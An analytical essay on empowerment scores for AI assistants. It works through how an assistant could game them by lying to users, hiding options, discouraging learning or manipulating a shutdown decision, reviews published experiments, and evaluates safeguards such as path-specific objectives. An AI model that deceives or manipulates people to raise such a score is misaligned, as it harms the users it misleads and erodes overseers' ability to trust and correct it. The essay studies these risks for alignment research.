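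### Making an option seem unavailable

An assistant can also mislead a person about their own options. Suppose a commuter can take the train, which gets them to work on time 95% of the time, or cycle along the river, which does so 60% of the time. With β = 3, a commuter who knows these odds and wants to be punctual takes the train 74% of the time and arrives on time 86% of the time. If the assistant falsely says a flood has closed the river path, they take the train 95% of the time and arrive on time 93% of the time. If punctuality is the only goal on the list, the lie raises their individual power from −0.44 to −0.21 bits.

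But the commuter might also want to ride along the river for its own sake. Adding that goal to the list means the lie lowers individual power from 0.72 to 0.16 bits. Someone who wants the ride but thinks the path is closed expects neither route to provide it, so under the Boltzmann rule they pick a route at random and get their ride only half the time.

A complete list of goals doesn't always prevent this kind of lie. Suppose the assistant puts "out of order" signs on two of the drinks panel's four working buttons, and the person believes the signs and ignores those buttons. For someone with β = 1, this raises the score from −0.15 to 0.10 bits, just as removing the buttons would. But if the person is equally likely to want any of the four drinks, their chance of getting the one they want falls from 48% to 37%.

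These lies work only if the person doesn't know the assistant's policy. Emmons and colleagues prove that someone who knows the policy and how the situation works can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. This holds even if the assistant withholds information, although the person is then less certain. If the two hunters knew that the assistant always promises a partner, they would learn nothing from the promise and would again consider a partner 41% likely. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, people can't observe the assistant's policy, so its lies can work.

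### Steering people towards choices they make reliably

Because Heitzig and Potham let β depend on the situation, an assistant can also raise individual power by moving people into situations where its estimate of β is higher. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that researchers often choose a fixed value of β by rule of thumb. For estimating β in each situation, Heitzig and Potham cite research that classifies mental workload from recordings of brain activity. Such estimates could make the human model more accurate, but an assistant can raise them either by teaching people or by keeping them to what they already do well.

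Suppose a cook makes four familiar dishes with β = 4. With a wider selection of sixteen dishes, their β is 2, but lessons would raise it to 4. Each dish is a possible goal, and ζ = 2.

| Situation | Chance of making the intended dish | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Four familiar dishes | 95% | 1.85 bits |
| Sixteen dishes, before the lessons | 33% | 0.80 bits |
| Sixteen dishes, after the lessons | 78% | 3.30 bits |

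Teaching eventually gives the best result, but the cook's power is lower until the lessons are over. If the assistant adds up the bits for each evening with a discount factor of 0.99, teaching is worthwhile if it takes no more than 86 evenings. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is eight evenings. The 2026 objective gives extra weight to periods when people have little power. When the parameters that control this weighting, ξ and η, are both set to 1, the limits drop to 46 evenings for a discount factor of 0.99 and four for 0.9.

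An impatient assistant would therefore prefer that the cook stick to the four familiar dishes. To encourage this, it could tell the cook that new recipes nearly always fail. The cook would make few mistakes, so the estimate of β would stay high and wouldn't show that the assistant had discouraged the cook. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to teach people useful skills, and these numbers support that expectation when the assistant is patient and the skill doesn't take too long to learn.

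### Whether a beneficial false belief is acceptable

Korsgaard's *What's Wrong With Lying?* sets out three views of why lying is wrong: intuitionists think it is wrong in itself, consequentialists think it is wrong because it does harm, and Kantians think it violates the autonomy of the person lied to. The consequentialist objection is weakest in the game of cooperation and defection, where the lie gives both people a 75% chance of success.

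*Respectful Lying* (2016) argues that lying to an innocent and generally competent person can sometimes respect her autonomy. One reason to think deception undermines autonomy is that it stops people from acting effectively on their own goals. This objection doesn't apply when someone can achieve a freely chosen goal only because they hold a false belief, as might happen when a placebo relieves a patient's pain.

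The two games give this defence little support, because honest alternatives work almost as well as the lies. Honest recommendations give each person a 69% chance, compared with 75% when the assistant lies, and an honest conversation between the hunters gives them 0.16 bits, compared with 0.18. The case for lying would be stronger if the assistant could offer neither alternative.

Deception can also undermine autonomy by putting one person's will under another's authority. In the game of cooperation and defection, each person cooperates because the assistant chose a belief that would make them cooperate. Someone who learned that the other was about to cooperate would defect and be certain to succeed. The assistant hides this from them partly for the other person's benefit. The same happens in the stag hunt if the assistant lies to only one hunter. That hunter's power rises to 0.11 bits, and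 the other hunter's rises to 0.10 bits.

*Respectful Lying* attributes to Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill the view that respecting someone's autonomy means treating them in a way they could consent to. Two people might well agree in advance to let the assistant deceive them whenever both would gain. But if they knew exactly when it would lie, they would stop believing it. They could still agree to be deceived at times they can't identify, which requires much more trust in the assistant's judgement than agreeing to a particular lie.

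In *Autonomy and Benevolent Lies*, an essay in his 1991 book *Autonomy and Self-Respect*, Thomas Hill points out that even well-intentioned lies sometimes come to light and damage trust. The hunters would soon find out, because half the time the promised partner doesn't come. The one-step calculation leaves out this loss of trust, and a longer one would include it only if the human model predicted that people would stop trusting the assistant. Hill also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the lie being discovered. As *A Time to Lie* (2011) summarises it, respecting people's autonomy involves giving them a realistic picture of their situation, especially if they ask for it, even when the truth is painful. So if a hunter asks whether the other will come, the assistant should say that the chance is 41%.

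A designer could try to make the score reflect whether the person is correctly informed by adding "knowing the true odds" to the list of goals. Adding it to the original two goals in the stag hunt would make individual power 1.01 bits with the truth and 0.18 bits with the lie. But this treats being correctly informed as one goal among many, and it would count for very little on a list of a thousand goals. Someone who shares Hill's view would say the assistant shouldn't trade honesty against other goals at all.

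Heitzig and Potham question whether such manipulation is undesirable, since they say it happens only when it raises total power. That argument also depends on the assistant's calculation being right. In the stag hunt, adding the ordinary wish for something to eat was enough to reverse the result. A hunter who knew the true odds could notice the mistake and go after a hare, but a hunter who trusted the assistant's odds would have no reason to do so.

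## What experiments and observed use show so far

The hunters, the cook and the tea drinker are invented examples, but researchers have built working assistants that raise a score of someone's power. Most of the published results are encouraging. However, few of these assistants could have raised the score by changing the person, so their good behaviour is only weak evidence that assistants won't game it.

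### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2020. A simulated person started in a grid of heavy blocks, either in a corner behind two blocks or in the centre with a block on every side. Over 100 trials with random goals, they recorded how often the person reached the goal and how many steps the successful trials took.

| Assistant | Start in corner | Start in centre |
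|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, true one missing | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

The empowerment assistant was slower but never failed. It couldn't have inflated the score by changing the person's habits, because it assumed only that the person could step into any free square, regardless of how they actually chose their steps.

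The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program shared the controls but couldn't see where the flags were. It was rewarded for landing in the right place, with a small bonus for empowerment, based on the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random trial runs.

Du and colleagues first tested the bonus with simulated pilots. One took a wrong action 30% of the time and landed successfully in 11.6% of games when flying alone. An ordinary copilot reduced this to 8.5%, while the copilot with the bonus raised it to 30.7%. Then 20 people played 50 games with each copilot, in varying order. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot had made parts of the task easier. They reported more control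 over the craft too, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, and sometimes prevented landing altogether. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a score conflicting with a person's goal. But the copilot caused the conflict by taking over the thrusters, not by changing what the player believed or how they flew. The bonus was calculated from random commands rather than the player's own, so a more erratic player would not have raised it directly.

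### Cooking with a simulated partner

Myers and colleagues tested effective empowerment in 2024 with Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. A program trained to copy recorded play stood in for the person. The researchers compared their assistant with one that inferred the person's reward, one that used Du and colleagues' method, and one that acted at random. The table gives the average task reward.

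| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Reward inference did no better than a random assistant in two of the kitchens and barely better in the third, so beating it proves little. The random assistant is the more useful comparison, and effective empowerment beat it by 21% to 40%.

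Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing whether the assistant would game its score. The assistant could have raised the score by looking for situations in which the copied player acted erratically. Myers and colleagues measured task reward separately from the score, and found that the pair cooked more. They would probably have cooked less if the assistant had relied heavily on erratic behaviour.

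A smaller amount of gaming could still have gone unnoticed, because nobody separated influence that served the recipe from influence that came from random moves. In one run, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues present this as following the person's lead. But finishing the nearly full pot might have produced a meal sooner, so the assistant may also have been choosing influence over reward.

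The copied player had no beliefs about the assistant that a message could change. Myers and colleagues list the lack of real people as a limitation, since real people's policies may differ from simulated ones.

### Fetching a key

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested their own framework with a robot and a person in a small grid. A locked door separated the person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It learned by trial and error to increase the person's individual power over time.

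In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. It had to move because standing in the doorway would have blocked the person just as the door had. Nobody had programmed this sequence. The robot learned it because access to new squares raised the score.

The grid offered none of the opportunities for gaming described in earlier sections. It contained only one person, so the robot couldn't mislead anyone about what other people would do. The robot also had no menu to shorten and no messages to send. Apart from some exploration during training, the simulated person followed the policy that the robot had learned as its human model, so the robot had no mistaken estimate of their skill to exploit.

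Five successes are also a small sample, since a robot that failed in 45% of runs would still succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time. Heitzig and Potham call the experiment a proof of concept. They derived their prediction about false beliefs from calculation, not from the robot's behavior, and they ask for tests in large environments with real people.

### Suggesting code

Empower, the assistant that learns to write only predictable text, has had the most realistic test. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the researchers first used a language model in place of the programmer. They trained the assistant on 4,138 programming-contest questions, each with an attempted solution written by that same model rather than a person. On 554 new problems, the simulated programmer's success rate with one version of Empower was more than double its rate with the strongest alternative.

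Then 18 people tried Empower in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, Empower and the same underlying model without the extra training. The second assistant was limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion.

| | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 of 18 (78%) | 4 of 18 |
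| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions than the other assistant, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. These figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant.

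The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The p-value of 0.015 for the preference result comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The p-value of 0.0002 for acceptance is roughly what we get if we treat the 9,700 or so suggestions as independent, although they went to only 18 people. Eleven of the 18 found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily happen by chance.

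The study couldn't have shown an assistant learning to game its score, because training ended before any participant used the assistant. It could have revealed whether the assistant made decisions that the programmer would have wanted to make. Participants deleted fewer characters when using Empower, which is some evidence that it made fewer of these decisions, although people delete only what they notice.

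The 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents its results as the first, to the researchers' knowledge, to show that training can make an AI assistant empower its user in a real setting. The study measured whether people liked and used the suggestions, which is a reasonable sign of help. It didn't measure what programs they could have written with each assistant.

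### What a test of gaming would need

None of these experiments had both a person whose beliefs or habits could affect the score and an independent measure of what that person could do. The players and programmers were real people who could have learned bad habits, but the scores didn't depend on those habits. In Overcooked, the score did depend on behaviour, but the person was simulated from past play.

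A better test might use the drinks panel. An experimenter could let an assistant control the labels, messages and menu for a month while rewarding it for raising its estimate of the person's power. Before and after that month, the experimenter would name drinks at random, pay the person for each one they obtained and count the successes. The list of drinks would have to come from the original panel's wiring. A list taken from the assistant's menu would leave out juice if the assistant had removed it, so the test would miss the removal.

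The assistant would have gamed the score if its estimate rose while the success rate fell. If both rose, the experimenter would still want to know what the person believed about the panel, since a useful false belief could also raise both. Comparing assistants that use different scores would show whether, for example, effective empowerment leads to more random pressing than individual power.

### When helping one person takes power from another

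More recently, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* showed that an assistant can raise one person's empowerment score while reducing someone else's power. Researchers at the University of Washington generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. The two simulated people planned routes to their goals, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal.

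The bystander counted as disempowered if their effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened across the 100 grids in each row.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
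| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any decrease, however small. If the researchers set no further threshold, an assistant with no systematic effect could reach a rate near 50% through noise alone. Most of the rates are therefore hard to interpret by themselves, but noise can't explain the 96% rate.

Individual runs give clearer evidence of harm. In one, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment pushed boxes, which it couldn't pull back, towards the bystander's goal. It then stood on the goal for the rest of the run while the bystander kept trying to reach it. In another, a bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because freeing the bystander wouldn't have increased the user's empowerment.

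The difference in the last row probably depends on how each assistant models the bystander. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to remove it. When calculating the user's future options, the empowerment-maximising assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them. If this explanation is right, an assumption about the bystander's behaviour changed how the assistant treated the bystander, even though the reward concerned the user.

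The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward.

This is a harmful side effect, but it isn't gaming in the sense used here, since the user may really have gained the power that the score recorded. The simulated people followed fixed policies, so the assistant couldn't change the habits of either one.

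### What happens in real conversations

Evidence that assistants change what real people believe and do comes from ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. This is very different from counting the goals a person can attain. The lie in the stag hunt raised both hunters' individual power, but by this definition it disempowered them because it gave them a false belief. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a satellite receiver loses a skill but isn't disempowered.

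A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- Reality distortion potential is severe when, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- Value judgement distortion potential is severe when the person systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant.
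- Action distortion potential is severe when the person hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. Each of the other two occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At the first rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

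About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Tests that use only programming tasks, such as those in the Empower study, may therefore miss the areas where assistants influence people most.

When the assistant distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily. In some groups of conversations, it confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution, and people treated each confirmation as further proof. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told people how many hours to wait before sending them. People often seemed to send the messages with little or no change.

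Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or real-world action based on a false belief. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later said things like "it wasn't me". They detected no cases for value judgements.

They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets. But rating errors could also make the figures too high. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but a "moderate" case rated "severe" would still meet that standard. When a category contains fewer than one conversation in a thousand, even rare errors can account for much of the total.

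These results support one premise of the gaming argument, that an assistant's words can change what people believe and do. They don't show an assistant doing this to raise an empowerment score, because Sharma and colleagues didn't study such a score. They do suggest that the score could miss whether people feel their actions are their own. A person who sends a persuasive message written by an assistant may attain more goals, which would raise their individual power even if they later felt that the message wasn't theirs.

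### Approval as a reward

Sharma and colleagues examined feedback that users had submitted and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. They also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which response people would prefer. Developers can use these predictions as a reward in training. The model's developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but on artificial prompts it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with greater potential for disempowerment.

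An assistant trained on approval could therefore learn to influence people in ways they would later regret. This concern predates the Claude data. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* cites a 2024 paper by Williams and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, as a reason to look for a training signal other than human preferences.

The Claude data don't establish that training on approval caused the patterns. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more. High ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide, which the person might still endorse after thinking about it.

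Empower avoids this particular incentive because its training doesn't use approval. If developers later retrained it on the suggestions people accepted, approval would become part of its reward, and the assistant could increase that reward by changing what people are willing to accept.

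## Safeguards that stop influence over the person from counting

An assistant gains nothing by changing what a person believes or does if the change can't affect its score. A designer could calculate the score without using the person's beliefs, fix the model of the person before the assistant starts work, or disregard only the changes that the assistant causes. Each method blocks some of the gains in the earlier examples but also removes some of the assistant's reasons to inform and teach people.

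### Scoring with the assistant's knowledge instead of the person's

The simplest change to individual power is to drop the prediction of how the person would act. For each goal, the assistant instead works out the best the person could do, using everything it knows about the world. In the formula for capability, a maximum over the person's actions replaces the expectation over their predicted choices:

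C(s, g) = γ × max over the person's actions of (expected value of C(s′, g))

The score then covers all existing options, whether or not the person has noticed them. The table shows the score for the earlier examples, with ζ = 2 and no discount.

| What the assistant does | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the tea drinker to press buttons at random | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Hides 17 of the 19 drinks | 4.25 bits | 1 bit |
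| Falsely tells the commuter that the river path has flooded | 0.93 bits | 0.93 bits |
| Falsely promises each hunter that the other will hunt the stag | 0.23 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Tells the office worker about the number 14 bus | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

Random pressing no longer affects the score, and hiding drinks lowers it, because the formula assumes that the person would find the right button on any menu, however long. But the lie to the hunters still raises the score, because the formula assumes the best choice only for the person whose power it measures. The assistant still has to predict what the other hunter will do, and that hunter joins in more often after hearing the lie. The assistant could assume that the other hunter always joins in, but then it would treat each hunter as able to catch a stag when they often can't.

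In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell makes the wider case for an AI that empowers people. He argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of people's values, because whatever they want in the long run, they will need things like health, knowledge, wealth and influence. A capable enough system would predict possible futures, find the people in them and estimate how much influence those people would have. It would do this with its own model of the world, which would eventually be much better than people's.

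The assistant's knowledge might be a better guide than the person's. Suppose a child at the top of a staircase wants to get past a safety fence and doesn't know that it prevents falls. As far as the child can tell, the fence only limits where they can go. An assistant that knows what a fall can do would see that a serious injury would limit the child far more.

But the assistant also has to predict what the child will do. Suppose the child can reach eight places with the fence and 16 without it, and a serious fall would leave them with 0 bits. Someone who always made the best choice would walk downstairs safely, so removing the fence would raise their score from 3 bits to 4. The fence is worth keeping only if the chance of a fall is above 25%, and that chance depends on how real children behave. The example therefore supports using the assistant's knowledge to predict what actions lead to,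 which Heitzig and Potham already do, but it doesn't support ignoring how the person acts. A defender of the simpler score could reply that human mistakes are very hard to model, and that a wrong estimate of them produced the two-drink menu.

The assistant's judgement can also be short-sighted. Cannell's essay describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant in a grid world helped another agent by increasing the number of places it could reach. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it opened a door and moved out of the way. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the agent from entering a tunnel because the agent would have had few options inside, even though there was a high reward at the end.

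The last row of the table shows the main drawback of this design. The bus already has full credit, so the assistant gains nothing by mentioning it. If speaking used even a little battery power, the assistant would stay silent, but it would still gain from a second bus line that nobody hears about.

Heitzig and Potham point out a similar problem with channel-capacity empowerment, which also ignores what people believe. An assistant that maximised it would have no reason to make commitments that help people predict what it will do. It also wouldn't ask people to confirm an order, because it wouldn't allow for mistakes. For example, the robot with two unlabelled buttons would get a full score without labelling them, because the robot already knows which one brings tea.

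Cannell recognises a more extreme version of this problem. Typing the right short sequence of characters would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but you have no feasible way to find it. Channel capacity still counts this money as practically yours. He suggests counting only states that are realistically accessible, given the limits on what a physical mind can compute. This would exclude the cryptocurrency and give the assistant a reason to mention the bus. But to set those limits for a person, the assistant would again need a human model, this time of what the person knows and can work out.

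### Freezing the human model

A designer who wants the score to reflect how people behave could measure their behaviour before the assistant influences it, and never update the measurement. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an earlier proposal of this kind, in which a system learns a model of a person's preferences, freezes it and uses it to supply the reward. With a frozen model, the tea drinker's effective empowerment score no longer rises when they press at random.

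If the designer freezes only the rule that predicts how people act in each situation, the lie to the hunters still works, because the rule correctly predicts that people who expect a partner are more likely to hunt the stag. To block the lie, the designer also has to calculate the score as if the hunters still held their original beliefs.

Freezing the model doesn't help if it was already wrong. An assistant that underestimates how reliably people choose still gains just as much from hiding 17 drinks. It also can no longer discover its mistake, however often the person presses the right button.

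A frozen model also leaves out any skill the person gains from teaching. Lessons would raise the cook's power with all 16 dishes from 0.80 to 3.30 bits, but the frozen score would stay at 0.80, so the assistant has no reason to offer lessons. Even if the model was accurate when the designer froze it, it becomes outdated if the cook learns all 16 dishes from a friend. The assistant could then raise its estimate from 0.80 to 1.85 bits by hiding all but the four dishes that were familiar before, although this would reduce the cook's real power from 3.30 to 1.85 bits.

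The designer could measure the person again every year, but an assistant that plans more than a year ahead would then have a reason to influence the next measurement. Farquhar and colleagues find a similar weakness in a method by Krueger and colleagues, which moves each system to a different environment at every step so that it doesn't benefit from its own influence. Each system returns to the same environment after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakens the incentive to influence that environment but doesn't remove it.

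### Removing one causal path

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more selective method. The assistant's action can affect the score by changing the world or by changing the person:

```
assistant's action ───→ buses, buttons, menus ───→ score
        │                                            ▲
        └─────→ person's beliefs and habits ─────────┘
```

They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example. A path-specific objective rewards the assistant for its effects on the rest of the world but not for effects that pass through the delicate part. For the person's beliefs, the calculation has three steps:

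1. Choose a default action, such as saying nothing.
2. Predict what the person would believe after the default action.
3. Score each possible action by combining its effects on the world with the beliefs from step 2.

The beliefs in this calculation are the same for every action, so no action can score higher by changing them. If the designer uses the person's current beliefs in step 2, the method is the same as freezing them. But the designer can instead predict how the person would have changed without the assistant. If the cook would have learned the 16 dishes from a friend anyway, the calculation includes that knowledge, and the assistant no longer gains by limiting the cook to four.

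A path-specific objective doesn't require the assistant to keep the delicate part of the world unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes them in. With the path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it takes the long route. If it has already pushed the person in by accident, it takes the short route, and the objective gives it no reason to help them out of the water.

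In the earlier examples, this method removes the reward for making the tea drinker erratic. It also removes the reward for lying to the hunters, provided the designer treats both hunters' beliefs as delicate. It doesn't prevent the assistant from hiding drinks based on a wrong model, because that gain comes from changing the menu rather than the person.

### Influence without an incentive

An assistant can influence people even if it gains nothing from doing so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, the path-specific objective, on simulated software that recommended articles to ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, so software trained to get clicks had an incentive to make their tastes more predictable. The path-specific objective slowed this change in tastes but didn't stop it, and didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations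 changed users' tastes somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and say is hard to prove.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which such a safeguard allows harmful side effects. An AI system can manipulate the person who decides whether to shut it down, and it gets a separate reward for doing so. The system uses causal indifference, a path-specific objective that ignores its influence on the person's decision. This gives it no reason to seek or avoid that influence, so it manipulates the person to get the reward. Half the time the person would prefer to shut the system down, but after being manipulated they may not ask it to shut down. On average, they end up worse off than if they had shut it down at the start.

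An assistant that gains nothing from causing false beliefs also has no reason to avoid causing them. For example, it would leave out the fact that the bus doesn't run on Sundays if that made a message shorter and saved some battery power.

### Deciding which paths should count

True statements and lies both affect the score through the person's beliefs. If the designer removes that path, the assistant gets no credit for mentioning the bus, just as it gets none with a frozen model. Carey and Everitt likewise criticize causal indifference for giving a system no incentive to inform people properly. A more detailed diagram could have separate paths for informing and manipulating, but the designer would first have to decide which messages inform and which manipulate. Byrnes doubts that anyone can define that distinction precisely enough.

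Farquhar and colleagues let the designer choose what to treat as delicate. In their simulation, they treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, because they assumed that a service may win loyalty by giving good recommendations. Someone who uses an app more than they would like might disagree with that assumption.

A designer might treat something about a person as delicate because there is no well-defined or acceptable way to rank the alternatives, as with political views, or because people might not trust the designer to specify the ranking. Neither reason applies to beliefs about a bus timetable, which are either right or wrong. A designer could therefore stop counting influence through the person's tastes and values but still count influence through factual beliefs, with a penalty for false ones. Influence through skills could count too, since few people object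 to becoming better at something they want to do.

The person could also decide which kinds of influence count. A cook might want the assistant to get credit for teaching them new dishes, but not for changing what they like to eat. They would have to decide this before the assistant could influence the decision.

### Estimating what the person would have believed

Once the assistant has spoken, nobody can observe what the person would have believed if it had stayed silent. An experiment could estimate the average effect of a single message by withholding it from some people. But Farquhar and colleagues explain that when effects unfold over several steps, even experiments can't determine the path-specific effect, because one event can lie on both an allowed path and a removed path.

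For example, suppose the assistant persuades the bus company to run a second line past the office. The new bus gives the person another way home, which should count toward their empowerment. But the person may also see the bus through the window, and the resulting change in their beliefs shouldn't count. The calculation therefore requires a world in which the bus passes the window but the person's beliefs are the same as if it had never come. No experiment can create that world, and a simulation can do so only if its designer makes further assumptions about how people form beliefs.

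An inaccurate estimate doesn't bring back the incentive to change beliefs, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the assistant's action. But it can make the score wrong in other ways. If the designer wrongly predicts that the cook would have learned nothing without the assistant, the assistant will again gain by limiting the cook to four dishes. The default action is also hard to choose, because someone who has relied on an assistant for years might know less if it suddenly stopped responding than if they had never used it.

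### Learning that the assistant can't steer

An assistant that learns its model of a person while helping them might influence what it learns. Suppose it thinks the tea drinker's reliability, β, is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If it treated the person's success rate as a direct measure of β, it could raise its estimate of β by offering two buttons instead of 19, because people make fewer mistakes on a short menu.

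The assistant can't do this if it accounts for the length of the menu. With two buttons, a success raises the probability that β is 3 from 50% to 57%, and a failure lowers it to 15%. With 19 buttons, a success raises it to 80%, and a failure lowers it to 35%. If each probability is weighted by how likely the assistant thinks that result is, the average is 50% for either menu. The assistant can choose how much it learns, but it can't expect to move its estimate in a particular direction. A learning process with this property is called unriggable.

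This calculation assumes that β is a fixed fact about the person, but the assistant can change β if it can teach or confuse them. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem in systems that learn what to maximise while they are already acting. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the paper requires that the system's actions not influence this learning. It suggests a reward function based on what would have happened if the system hadn't acted. Applied to the human model, this would remove the incentive to change β, but the designer would again have to estimate what the person would have been like without the assistant.

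### Predictions that change what they predict

Even an honest assistant influences people when it announces a performative prediction, such as the odds of finding a partner in the stag hunt. Heitzig and Potham suggest that counterfactual querying might deal with such predictions, citing *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). In that design, an AI predictor treats announcing a prediction as an action whose consequences it can forecast. A separate program can then query the predictor about what would happen after each possible announcement and look for one that would come true. For the two hunters, the program would arrive at 41%.

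Several different predictions may each come true if announced, as in the earlier example where confidence made a person more likely to keep choosing correctly. Bengio and colleagues let the separate program choose among them using explicit criteria. The announcement still influences the person, but people can audit the criteria.

Sometimes no prediction comes true. In the game of cooperation and defection, people who hear that the other player is more than 40% likely to cooperate will defect, and those who hear a lower figure will cooperate. At exactly 40%, both actions are equally good. If people decide by tossing a coin, half cooperate, so this prediction is also wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing a prediction that comes close to minimising the error, which here would be 40%.

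They also require the predictor to learn from a fixed set of data, and they bar developers from rewarding it for what happens after people hear its predictions. This could reduce the "wishful thinking" that Heitzig and Potham worry about, because the predictor would get no reward for a convenient mistake about people. But the safety argument covers only the predictor, not an agent that uses its predictions. An assistant that maximised individual power could use the predictor to find out what would happen if it lied to the hunters, and an honest predictor would predict that the lie would work.

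*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having predictors compete in a zero-sum game that rewards honest predictions of what would follow from each possible decision. The paper demonstrates this only in a toy environment, and its theory assumes that all the predictors have the same information.

### Uncertainty about what manipulation does

An assistant might also leave people alone because it doesn't know how manipulation would affect them. In an example by Carey and Everitt, a person wants one of three things, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and asks an AI system for it. The system can first manipulate the person, which changes what they ask for but not what they want. In one version, manipulation shifts the request up by one, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. In the other, it shifts the request down by one. (The paper's text describes the second person as always reporting accurately,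 but the figure caption and the stated solution fit a downward shift.)

If the system knows which way the request will shift, it can reverse the shift and give the person what they want. The table shows the person's average benefit, on a scale where shutting the system down is worth zero.

| What the system does | It is right about the shift | It is wrong about the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulates the person, then reverses the expected shift | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
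| Doesn't manipulate, and follows the request | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A drinks machine could persuade people who want tea to ask for coffee, and then serve them tea. Carey and Everitt use this example against cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which the system tries to learn what a person wants and provide it. An assistant that maximises individual power could behave the same way, because the people would still attain their goal of getting tea, so their individual power would be undiminished.

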